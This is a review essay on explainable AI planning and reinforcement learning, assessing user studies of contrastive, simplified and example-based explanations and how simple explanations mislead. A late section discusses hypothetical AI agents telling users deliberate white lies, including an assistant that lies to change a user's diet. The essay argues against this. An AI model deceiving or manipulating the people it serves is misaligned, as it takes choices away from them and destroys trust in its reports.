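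People asked between one and ten questions. Those with highlighting asked 5.1 on average and spent 24 minutes with the system, while those without highlighting asked 3.7 and spent 21 minutes. The extra questions could mean that highlighting made the system more useful, or that it drew attention to things people hadn't thought to question.

People who saw highlighting were more satisfied, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for those who didn't. Krarup and colleagues report a *p*-value of about one in ten million, but this overstates the evidence. It fits a test that treats some 160 answers as independent, although they came from only 20 people. The researchers also didn't check whether either group understood the plan better.

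In written comments, participants said they liked being able to compare plans, but several also wanted to know the rules behind the plan or the reasoning for a particular choice. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". These comments support the case for adding a reason to the comparison, though they come from only a handful of people.

*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) compared text with diagrams for explanations that correct a person's model of the task. In the diagrams, each action has slots for the facts it needs, and an empty or coloured slot shows which fact the person had missed or got wrong. A second kind of picture shows where things are at each stage of the plan. On average, people understood the explanations better with the visual system than with text. A detail that is hard to follow in a paragraph may therefore be easy to take in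 from a diagram, so results from text-only studies, such as the airport one, may not apply to other formats.

A later study of question-driven explanation, *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, puts a language model between the user and the planner so that people can ask questions in ordinary language. Its groups were much larger than those in the warehouse study. It left out people who never used the explanation interface, which is reasonable for testing whether the interface helps those who use it, but excludes the people who chose to have no explanation at all.

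## Controlled experiments with learned agents: partial against complete explanations

The planners in those experiments worked from a description of facts and actions that researchers could simplify and show to people. An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has no such description. It learns from rewards and penalties, and its policy usually consists of thousands or millions of numbers in a neural network. To explain the agent, someone has to build a simpler model of what it does or show people samples of its behaviour.

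One way to build a simpler model is to train a decision tree to copy the agent. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a situation, ending in an action. For *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) recorded what video-game agents did over 1,000 rounds of each game, then fitted trees and two kinds of equation to the records. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees scored almost exactly as well as the agents they copied. In a moon-landing game, one tree matched its agent's action in 78% of situations but earned only 46% of the agent's score. One of the equations matched the same agent less often (73%) but earned nearly twice its score.

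Disagreements between a copy and the agent add up over a run. If the copy matches the agent 78% of the time, independently at each step, it has only an 8% chance of matching it for ten steps in a row. A copy can be right about most single actions and still misrepresent where the agent ends up. It also lacks the guarantee that a sound simplification provides. Because a copy can do better or worse than the original, the agent may be able to reach a score that the copy cannot.

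People can also follow a tree without understanding what its tests mean. The first test in the Ms. Pac-Man tree is whether F13 is at most 0.81, where F13 is one of 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action the tree would choose, and measured their speed, accuracy and trust. People can get every answer right by comparing numbers, without learning what F13 stands for or why the agent moved.

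### Describing only the differences

If a person already knows one way of behaving, an explanation could cover only the situations where the agent acts differently. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether this makes a policy easier to follow. Participants saw a 20-by-20 maze with one square marked and used a decision tree to predict the agent's move from that square.

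A complete tree always ended in a move. A contrastive tree gave the move only where the agent differed from an imaginary player called Alice, and otherwise ended in "same as Alice". Participants had to memorise Alice's rule: go up if your vertical position is below 10, otherwise go down, and stay put if the way is blocked. When tested halfway through, 98% of them still knew it.

Small trees had four or five endings, each reached after at most three questions, while large trees had nine or ten, each reached after at most five. Each participant made four predictions with each type of tree, one for every combination of sizes.

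| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Accuracy: complete, contrastive | Faster | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86%, 80% | No clear difference (*p* = 0.052) | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83%, 72% | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Large | 90%, 80% | Complete | No clear difference |
| Large | Small | 84%, 92% | No clear difference (*p* = 0.68) | No clear difference |

Complete trees did better on speed, perceived difficulty or both whenever they were no larger than the contrastive ones. When they were about twice as large, they did no worse. None of the differences in accuracy was significant, and Narayanan and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so they relied mainly on response times. (For two large trees, the paper gives a *p*-value of 0.007, but its test statistic implies about 0.00007.)

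The number of questions a person has to work through probably explains the last row. To predict a move, a person follows only one path through the tree, which took two or three questions in a small tree and four or five in a large one. But about half of the paths in the contrastive trees ended in "same as Alice", and the person then had to check Alice's rule, which takes up to two more questions. On those paths, the small contrastive tree required about as many steps as the large complete one.

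A contrast can even make an explanation longer. Suppose the agent always tries to go up. A complete explanation needs only one ending, "up". A contrastive explanation has to separate the part of the maze where Alice goes up from the part where she goes down, although the agent doesn't distinguish between them.

These results count against a simple version of the claim that an explanation only needs to answer the question asked. An explanation that leaves out what the person supposedly knows still requires them to recall it and combine it with what they have just read. Description length doesn't measure that work, so a system that estimated effort from length would have wrongly preferred the small contrastive trees.

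The results apply less to a user who asks why the robot didn't bring the coffee straight to the study. That user already has a foil in mind, whereas the participants had learned an arbitrary rule shortly before the test. Neither kind of tree gave a reason for any move. The agent's rules were random rather than learned, so there were no reasons to give. Participants might also have to predict a move almost anywhere in the maze, so an explanation of one decision couldn't have been enough. The study is most relevant to people who have to work alongside an agent and anticipate what it will do.

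Contrasts can be more useful when the task is a comparison. Narayanan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Amitai and Amir in which people were better at picking the stronger of two agents when shown where the agents disagreed than when shown a complete summary of each.

Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing practice questions. Everyone who remained used both types of tree, so the exclusions can't have made one group abler than the other, as may have happened in the airport study. But the results apply only to people who are comfortable reading decision trees, and the trees had only ten endings, far fewer than most learned policies would need. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to compare better if the complete ones are much larger.

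### Building a model from the user's concepts

Answering a "why not?" question about a learned agent requires some account of what its actions need and what they cost. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan and colleagues build only the parts of that account needed to answer the question. Their system doesn't need to read the agent's internal model, but it must be able to run the model to see what an action does in a given situation.

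One example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps over a skull to reach a key. The user provides concepts that seem relevant, such as being on a ladder or being next to the skull. The system uses examples with and without each concept to train a classifier, a program that detects whether the concept is present in a situation. The user then proposes a foil, such as walking left through the skull instead of jumping over it.

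The system runs the foil and finds the action that fails. It lists every concept that is absent at that moment, since any of them could be the missing precondition. Then it samples nearby situations by taking random steps from points in the plan and the foil. Whenever the action works in one of these situations, the system crosses off any listed concept that is absent there, because the action doesn't require it. For the skull, the remaining concept is "the skull is not on the left". If nothing remains, the user's concepts aren't enough to explain the failure, and the system can report that.

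If the foil works but costs too much, the system looks for a lower bound on the cost of each step. For an action *a* and concepts *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, the bound is

*C*_abs({*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ}, *a*) = the lowest cost of *a* in any situation where *c*₁ to *c*ₖ are all present.

For each step of the user's alternative plan, the system chooses a few concepts that set a lower bound on the step's cost, so that the bounds add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan. For instance, the agent's plan of jumping over the skull costs 20. If the user suggests attacking the skull instead, the system can reply that attacking costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left.

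State abstraction also keeps the lowest cost, but computes it from a complete model. Here the system uses a sample, whose lowest cost can be higher than the true minimum. Suppose attacking costs only 5 when the player holds a sword, and no sampled situation included a sword. The system would then state too high a minimum cost for attacking. It would still judge the user's foil correctly, because it has run that foil and added up the cost, but the reason it gave would be wrong.

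To limit such errors, the system calculates a confidence level for each reason. Common concepts are the hardest to confirm. If a concept is present in 95% of all situations, it will usually be present when an action works, whether or not the action needs it. If the classifiers are perfect, the concepts are independent, and the odds of the concept being a precondition start at even, ten successful samples that all include the concept raise those odds to only 1.7 to 1, compared with about 1,000 to 1 for a concept present in half of all situations. In tests on Montezuma's Revenge and two versions of Sokoban, the system found the right reason every time, but its confidence was only 51% in one case involving a very common concept.

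Sreedharan and colleagues then tested whether people wanted these reasons. Graduate students compared two answers to a question about a foil and chose the more useful one. When the foil failed, one answer named only the action that failed and the situation, while the other also gave the missing precondition. Of 20 students, 19 preferred to be told the precondition. When the foil cost too much, 16 of 20 preferred the answer with concepts to a plain list of what each step cost. (The published *p*-values don't match a simple binomial test, which gives 0.00004 and 0.012, but both preferences are too strong to put down to chance.)

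Sreedharan and colleagues had expected many students to prefer the shorter answers, since earlier research suggests that people like concise explanations. The result supports giving people more information, but it isn't evidence for giving them complete information, because even the longer answers gave only one of the missing preconditions. The students rated the completeness of the answers they chose at an average of 3.5 for failures and 3.2 for costs on a five-point scale, so they didn't think these answers covered everything.

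In a second experiment, students had three minutes to solve a Sokoban puzzle with a switch, like the one in the 2021 study of personalised explanations. After each impossible move, one group saw the missing precondition. The other group saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen an AI agent would focus on. The highlighted area always included the switch.

| Explanation | People | Average time (seconds) | Average steps |
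|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 | 53 |

Both differences were significant (*p* = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps), but the published spread of the times is puzzling. If the figures are standard deviations, the *p*-value for time should be far smaller. If they are 95% confidence intervals, some players must have gone well past the three-minute limit. Sreedharan and colleagues also discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those players didn't report looking at the explanation, which may have excluded the players who found it least useful.

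The large gap in time is due more to the kind of information than to the amount. The precondition identifies the rule the player broke, which is most of what they need to solve the puzzle. The saliency map shows where to look, but the player still has to guess the rule. Comparing the map with a sentence such as "something about the switch matters" would have been a fairer test of whether concepts are better than pictures.

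Newer studies support the same conclusion, but with smaller or less direct evidence. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of agents that work in teams. For "why not?" questions, participants saw a map on which the agents had failed a task, read which conditions had not been met, and then predicted what would happen on another map. They did better with these explanations than with an existing method that described each agent separately. Predicting a new case is a stronger test than choosing a preferred answer, because participants had to apply the reason they had been given.

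*CausalXRL* (2026) gave people a small causal diagram of the agent's behaviour near one situation. They got 8 out of 8 predictions right, more than the control group. The paper calls its results exploratory, and eight predictions are too few to establish how large the benefit is.

### Showing samples of behaviour

Instead of building a model, a system can show people selected moments from the agent's runs. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, select moments at which the choice of action makes a large difference. At each step of a run, their program notes the agent's preferred action and its second choice. It simulates what would happen over the next *k* steps after each one, and scores the moment as

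importance = |*V*(*s*_chosen) − *V*(*s*_alternative)|,

where *s*_chosen and *s*_alternative are the situations at the end of the two simulations and *V* is the agent's own estimate of how much reward it can expect from there. The highest-scoring moments become "contrastive highlights", pairs of clips that show both outcomes side by side. If both actions soon lead to the same situation, the score is zero and the program leaves that moment out. The foil is the agent's second choice, which may not be the alternative that the viewer had in mind.

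Clips show what would happen but not what the agent values about it. Reward decomposition shows this by giving a separate expected value for each type of reward. Suppose a coffee robot earns points for speed and loses them for spills. A shortcut might have an expected value of 8 for speed and −5 for spills, and a longer route 4 and −0.5. The longer route has the higher total, 3.5 against 3, and the separate values show that the robot prefers it because of the lower risk of spilling.

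Septon and colleagues gave people the clips, the numbers or both. Participants then judged, for each pair of rewards, which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent. In one study, each of 90 people saw a single type of explanation for three agents. In the other, 50 people saw all three types, each with a different agent. In both studies, people judged the agents' preferences significantly better with both clips and numbers than with either alone. Their confidence and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three types. The airport study also found a real difference that didn't show up in satisfaction ratings.

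This result also favours giving people more information, but of two different kinds, since the numbers give the agent's reasons for a choice and the clips show its consequences. The study doesn't test whether people would benefit from more clips or a longer list of numbers.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2023) presents a method for finding situations that the agent seems to be heading for. The method first finds the most likely path between every pair of situations under the agent's policy. A path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the method gives each step a length of −log(probability). These lengths add up to −log of the path's probability, so the shortest path is the most likely one.

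The program groups situations that the policy connects closely. Within each group, it picks a few "strategic states" that lie on many of the likeliest paths out of the group and are not too close together. In a maze of four rooms, the groups almost exactly matched the rooms, and the strategic states were the doors. Strategic states resemble the landmarks used in decomposition, but every successful run must pass through a landmark, while this agent only usually passes through a strategic state. Strategic states therefore help describe the agent's habits but can't be used to prove that a task is impossible. In larger games, the program considers only situations within six or eight moves of a starting point.

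To test the method, Luss and colleagues trained one agent to eat food in a small version of Pac-Man and another to hunt the ghost. People saw an explanation of one of the agents and chose whether the agent was eating, the agent was hunting, or the explanation was unclear. Some explanations showed groups of situations with their strategic states. Others showed five rules from a decision tree that copied the agent, with pictures of where each rule applied. After removing five probable duplicates, Luss and colleagues had responses from 32 people with technical backgrounds, who each answered ten questions for each type of explanation.

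People identified the agent correctly more often with strategic states than with the rules (*p* = 0.01). They chose "unclear" less than 5% of the time with strategic states and more than 25% with the rules. An "unclear" answer can't be correct, so some of the improvement may come from people being more willing to guess.

In this study, a few examples worked better than rules meant to cover the whole policy, whereas in the maze the complete trees did at least as well as the partial ones. This is probably because the tasks differed, and how complete an explanation has to be depends on what the person will use it for. Someone predicting a move from a particular square needs the rule for that square, but to recognise what an agent is trying to do, they need to see where a series of moves leads, which rules that give one action at a time don't show.

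### Teaching chess grandmasters

In the studies so far, the participants were new to the task, so a skilled person could have explained the agent's choices to them. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without using human games, is stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be read from its network with good accuracy.

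Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that the program uses and people don't. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. A concept is a set of weights, *v*, and the weighted sum *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered, and solved

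minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

*z*ₜ⁺ comes from the preferred line, *z*ₜ⁻ comes from the worse one, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the total size of the weights. Keeping this total small favours concepts that use few of the numbers. The method is contrastive because it looks for something the chosen line has more of than the rejected one. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

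Schut and colleagues tested each candidate concept on an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to see whether examples of the concept would help it play new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts fitted human games as well as AlphaZero's. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each got three or four. For each concept, they solved four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried four new puzzles. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. In one position, most players would have pressed their attack on the black king, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept its advantage.

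| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, results got better for eight, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published standard error of 0.12 is too small, because it would be about 0.32 even if the gains and losses were as similar in size as these counts allow. With an error of 0.32, the improvement would still be significant at the 5% level (*p* ≈ 0.02 at best), but by a much narrower margin than the paper implies.

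Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and suggest that the players may also have improved because AlphaZero's solutions prompted them to look for surprising moves in general, without learning any particular concept. When the pupil was a program, the researchers checked for this by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters. Splitting the puzzles at random between the two sets avoided deliberate bias, but with four puzzles per concept, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

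The grandmasters received examples without a simplified model or a stated criterion, so they had to work out what the examples had in common and why AlphaZero's moves were better. That may be reasonable for world champions, who routinely learn from chess puzzles, but a new user of a delivery robot would probably need more help. Even the champions missed 27 of the 51 puzzles in the second set, and one described an idea as "hard to spot" after seeing the solution.

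## Tests of whether simple explanations mislead

An explanation can be easy to follow and still leave a person with a false belief. This can happen in three ways, and researchers need a different measurement to detect each one:

- People may draw a false conclusion about something the explanation left out. A colleague who hears about the lift route but not about the lock on the security door might set off without a key. To detect this, a study has to ask questions that depend on the omitted details and compare the answers with those of people who saw the full model.
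- People may fail to notice that the agent is wrong. A study of this has to include plans with known mistakes. It also needs correct plans, because someone who rejects every plan will catch every mistake.
- People may feel that they understand when they don't. A study has to ask them how well they understand and also test them, then check whether the ratings match the scores.

The airport study measured none of these. None of its questions depended on an omitted detail, the plan contained no mistakes, and participants rated their satisfaction, not their own understanding.

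### Filling in what the explanation leaves out

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested explanations of a program that recommends music. They varied the explanations' soundness, or how truthfully each part described the program, and their completeness, or how much of the program they covered. "Accuracy" is a clearer word for this kind of soundness, which is unrelated to the one-way guarantee of a sound simplification.

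The program used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The most accurate explanations showed a sample of these trees, less accurate ones showed a single tree trained to copy them, and the least accurate showed a tree with only one question. More complete explanations covered more of the listeners whose tastes the program had used, and the most complete also gave an overview of the whole process. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight songs and said why they thought the program had chosen each one.

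Every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of the information it used. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the program took lyrics into account. People who received the most complete explanations made fewer of these mistakes, naming 4.6 false features on average compared with 6.3 for the others. They also named more true features (5.5 compared with 4.3), so they didn't make fewer mistakes just by saying less.

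Kulesza and colleagues expected medium accuracy and medium completeness to work best, but most people in that group scored among the lowest for understanding. Three of the four highest scores came from the group given the most accurate and most complete explanations. Explanations that were accurate but incomplete led to some of the worst scores. Each group had only four or five people, so these differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that leaving things out is harmless.

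Model simplification can reduce both completeness and accuracy. A model without the lock is less complete, and it also gives the wrong time for the lift route, 13 minutes instead of 15. Local approximation mostly reduces completeness, because it drops some actions but describes the rest correctly.

The music program made one choice at a time. In a plan, each step depends on earlier ones, so an explanation that leaves something out gives people more to guess about. People probably fill gaps in explanations of plans too, but this study can't show how often that would lead to a bad decision.

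### Missing the agent's mistakes

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides more direct evidence about whether people notice a bad plan. In the study, 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model much weaker than current ones. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the original plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the assistant as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

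At the planning stage, all participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans and combines the published figures for their two groups.

| Task | Original plan | People who trusted it | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 75% |
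| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 43% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95% | 92% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 86% | 94% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 15% |

On average, people trusted both the flawed plans and the correct plans 87% of the time, so their answers barely distinguished good plans from bad ones.

He and colleagues score trust harshly in places. They count trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although the assistant usually completed that task correctly. But they treat trust in the trip plan as justified, even though the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The currency task is the clearest case of a missed error, since the assistant never completed it correctly for these participants. The plan put both exchanges into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one exchange out.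 A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan mentioned both exchanges and would have looked fine to anyone who had forgotten the rule.

Participants were better at catching this mistake after the assistant had carried out the plan. Only 16% distrusted the currency plan when they read it, but 46% distrusted the result, so more than half still missed the mistake. This suggests that showing a run of the plan, as a witness does, can reveal mistakes that are hard to see in a list of steps.

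Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. Editing led to a few successes in the currency task (10% to 13%), but it made all three correct plans slightly worse on average. People who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at judging whether the results were right (a correlation of −0.20).

He and colleagues didn't vary how detailed the plans were, so their study can't show whether shorter plans would have hidden more mistakes or made them easier to find. One participant called the plans "far, far too detailed", and the researchers suggest letting people expand the steps they want to examine.

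Showing people how a system reached its answer can make them worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated flat prices with help from a statistical model. The model added up amounts for each feature of a flat, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some people saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions predicted the same price for almost every flat.

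The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it $700,000 higher than a one-bathroom flat of the same size, which was implausibly high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who couldn't (*p* = 0.003 and *p* < 0.001). In the third, everyone estimated the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

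The fourth experiment used only the two-feature version. Again, people who saw its workings made smaller corrections, unless a message told them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the message, seeing the workings made no clear difference for this flat (*p* = 0.996) or for an even more unusual one (*p* = 0.10), though the second result does not rule out a small effect.

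Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd layout because the model's workings overloaded them with information. But the two-feature version showed very little information, and in the earlier experiments people guessed its predictions more accurately than those of any other version. Perhaps people found a price more convincing when they could see where it came from. The warning would help under either explanation.

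These results count against showing a system's workings by default, but they don't favour short explanations over long ones, because the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistakes. The experiments also tested single predictions, where anyone can see at a glance that a flat has more bathrooms than bedrooms. People might miss even more mistakes in a plan, because a mistake there may not matter until several steps later.

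### When the agent's own model is wrong

The one-way guarantee relates the simplified model to the agent's model, not to the world, so it doesn't protect people from an agent's mistaken beliefs. But a smaller model may make some of these mistakes easier to find.

Suppose the mail robot believes there is a four-minute wait for the lift, but someone has repaired the lift and it now comes at once. The lift route really takes 11 minutes, so the robot is wrong to use the ramp, which takes 12. Its simplified model leaves out the lock and gives the lift route nine minutes of travel and four of waiting. The mistaken wait has to stay in the model, because without it the lift would look faster than the ramp. A colleague who knows about the repair has only the travel and waiting times to check.

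This works whenever the system simplifies only by deleting facts. If everything left in the smaller model is true, the criterion is also true of the real task, so a mistake that makes the answer wrong must still be in the model. Local approximation is less safe because it removes actions that the agent believes it can never use. If the robot chef wrongly believes that it can't reach the cake factory, the explanation will leave out the industrial mixer, and the user won't see the mistake.

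The explanation may also leave out the agent's own plan. If the ramp is blocked and the robot doesn't know it, a model of the lift route won't help the colleague discover the problem. The airport study can't show whether people notice these mistakes, because participants had no information about the trip that could contradict the system's model.

### Confidence without understanding

People often overrate how well they understand everyday devices, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure they know how a can opener works until they try to explain it. An explanation of a plan could create the same illusion, but few of the studies described here measured both how well people understood and how well they thought they did.

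The available results suggest that people's confidence is a poor guide. In Septon and colleagues' experiments, people judged an agent's preferences better with clips and numbers together, but they were no more confident. He and colleagues found that people's confidence in a plan was only weakly correlated with its quality (0.14). In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in a two-feature model whose workings they saw than in an eight-feature model that showed only its predictions. They didn't follow the two-feature model any more closely. The second experiment found no clear difference in confidence.

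Kulesza and colleagues' results come closest to showing an illusion of understanding. People given accurate but incomplete explanations trusted them more, but understood the program less well, than people given complete but inaccurate ones. Participants were also poor at telling what was wrong with an explanation. On a 21-point scale, their ratings of its accuracy and its completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points. Those given the least accurate but most complete explanations rated them as slightly more accurate than complete, the reverse of the truth. This evidence is only indirect, because people can trust an explanation without feeling that they understand the program.

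People can miss a system's mistake even without an illusion of understanding, because understanding why the system gives an answer doesn't always help them notice that the answer is wrong. The people who saw the workings of the two-feature price model did understand it better, as their guesses about its predictions showed.

### Simplified models in unfamiliar situations

A simplified model can also misdescribe a system even if it has passed every test on familiar cases. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They trained some on sequences of nested brackets, such as "([])", and measured how well the networks predicted the closing brackets.

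Researchers often try to understand a network by looking at a compressed version of the numbers it computes. Friedman and colleagues put compressed numbers back into one part of a network. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. It seems to have kept broad features, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer ones that the original needed for new patterns.

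Another simplification made the network attend only to the bracket it had scored highest. This version matched the original on new patterns of familiar depth but did slightly better on more deeply nested brackets. Someone who relied on it would instead have overestimated how well the original handled deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go (*p* ≤ 0.005), though not on Java code with deeper nesting. The gaps were largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. For one component, agreement on these words fell from 75% in Java to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The networks were small and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the sizes of these gaps may not apply to large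 language models.

These simplifications can err in either direction, as can a decision tree trained to copy an agent. A sound simplification of a planning model errs only towards optimism, but that guarantee may hold only for the starting situation used to build it. The chef's simplified model leaves out the industrial mixer because the robot is in a house. If someone takes the robot to a cake factory, the model still implies that the robot can't make batter, although it now could with the mixer.

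Decomposition can fail in the same way. A robot that starts with a finished cake no longer needs batter, so a model that treats batter as the goal would make the task look impossible. Deleting facts and removing chance are safer, because the bounds for those two methods hold from any starting situation. A system that reuses an explanation therefore needs to check whether the situation has changed, and a person who remembers the explanation may not know to check.

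### Explanations that are false on purpose

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* and *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati discuss whether an agent should ever tell a person something it knows to be untrue.

Suppose the searcher in the earthquake example tells the teammate that the whole direct path has collapsed, instead of listing every pile of rubble. The teammate quickly and correctly concludes that the longer path is better. The case for this white lie is that it saves time in an emergency and leads to the same decision as the truth.

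But the teammate may still believe the direct path is impassable after the decision has been made, and so might not try to reach someone trapped halfway along it. A model that leaves out some of the rubble may instead lead the teammate to a blocked passage. They would at least discover that mistake when they got there, whereas people rarely test a route they believe is impossible.

*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives a different kind of example, in which a personal assistant tells its user white lies to make them eat healthily. This is harder to defend as an explanation because the lie is meant to change what the user does, whereas the searcher's lie gives the teammate an easier reason for a true conclusion. Even if the user benefits, the assistant has made the choice for them.

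Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that a practical explanation must be relevant to the question, help the person act in a more informed way, and at least approximate the truth, but need not be strictly true. Their example is Newton's mechanics, which still explains a great deal although relativity is more accurate. A model without the lock could meet these conditions for someone comparing two routes, but not for someone about to take the lift without a key. The assistant's lies would probably fail the second condition, because they leave the user less informed. Besold and Uckelman don't settle how much truth an explanation needs, so their account doesn't clearly separate a simplification from a white lie.

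One way to tell whether a simple explanation misleads is to ask whether it would still hold if the agent admitted what it had done. If a robot admits that its model leaves out the lock, its explanation still holds, because the lift is still slower than the ramp. But if a searcher admits that the path hasn't collapsed, the explanation fails, and the searcher has to give a new one that starts with the rubble.

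The main objection to allowing white lies is that they would be hard to limit. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues warn that an agent that can model what people believe can also manipulate people, who may not realise that an apparently simple tool is doing so. The same techniques can produce both helpful and deceptive explanations. Besold and Uckelman also point out that explaining a system through a simpler stand-in may cause problems in establishing legal responsibility. An explanation that satisfies a user may not be accurate enough for an accident investigation.

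### Telling people that a model is simplified

In their theory of simplification, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend telling people that they are looking at a simplified model. Such a label seems like an easy way to prevent false conclusions, but the airport study didn't compare explanations with and without one.

The closest evidence is the warning about the unusual flat, which helped people correct the price. It appeared next to the case it applied to, named the problem, and included a request to take it into account. A label such as "this model leaves out some details" has none of these features, and people might soon ignore it if it appeared on every explanation. Accurate information about what a model contains may not be enough either, since Kulesza and colleagues' participants kept assuming that the music program used other information even though they had a complete list of what it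 used.

A direct test could use the airport trip, since someone who relies on the simplified model's travel time will usually be late. Researchers could give three groups the simplified explanation, adding a general label for the second group and a specific warning that trains may not arrive for the third, then ask everyone when they would leave home. A useful warning would make people allow more time without making them doubt that the trip takes at least an hour.
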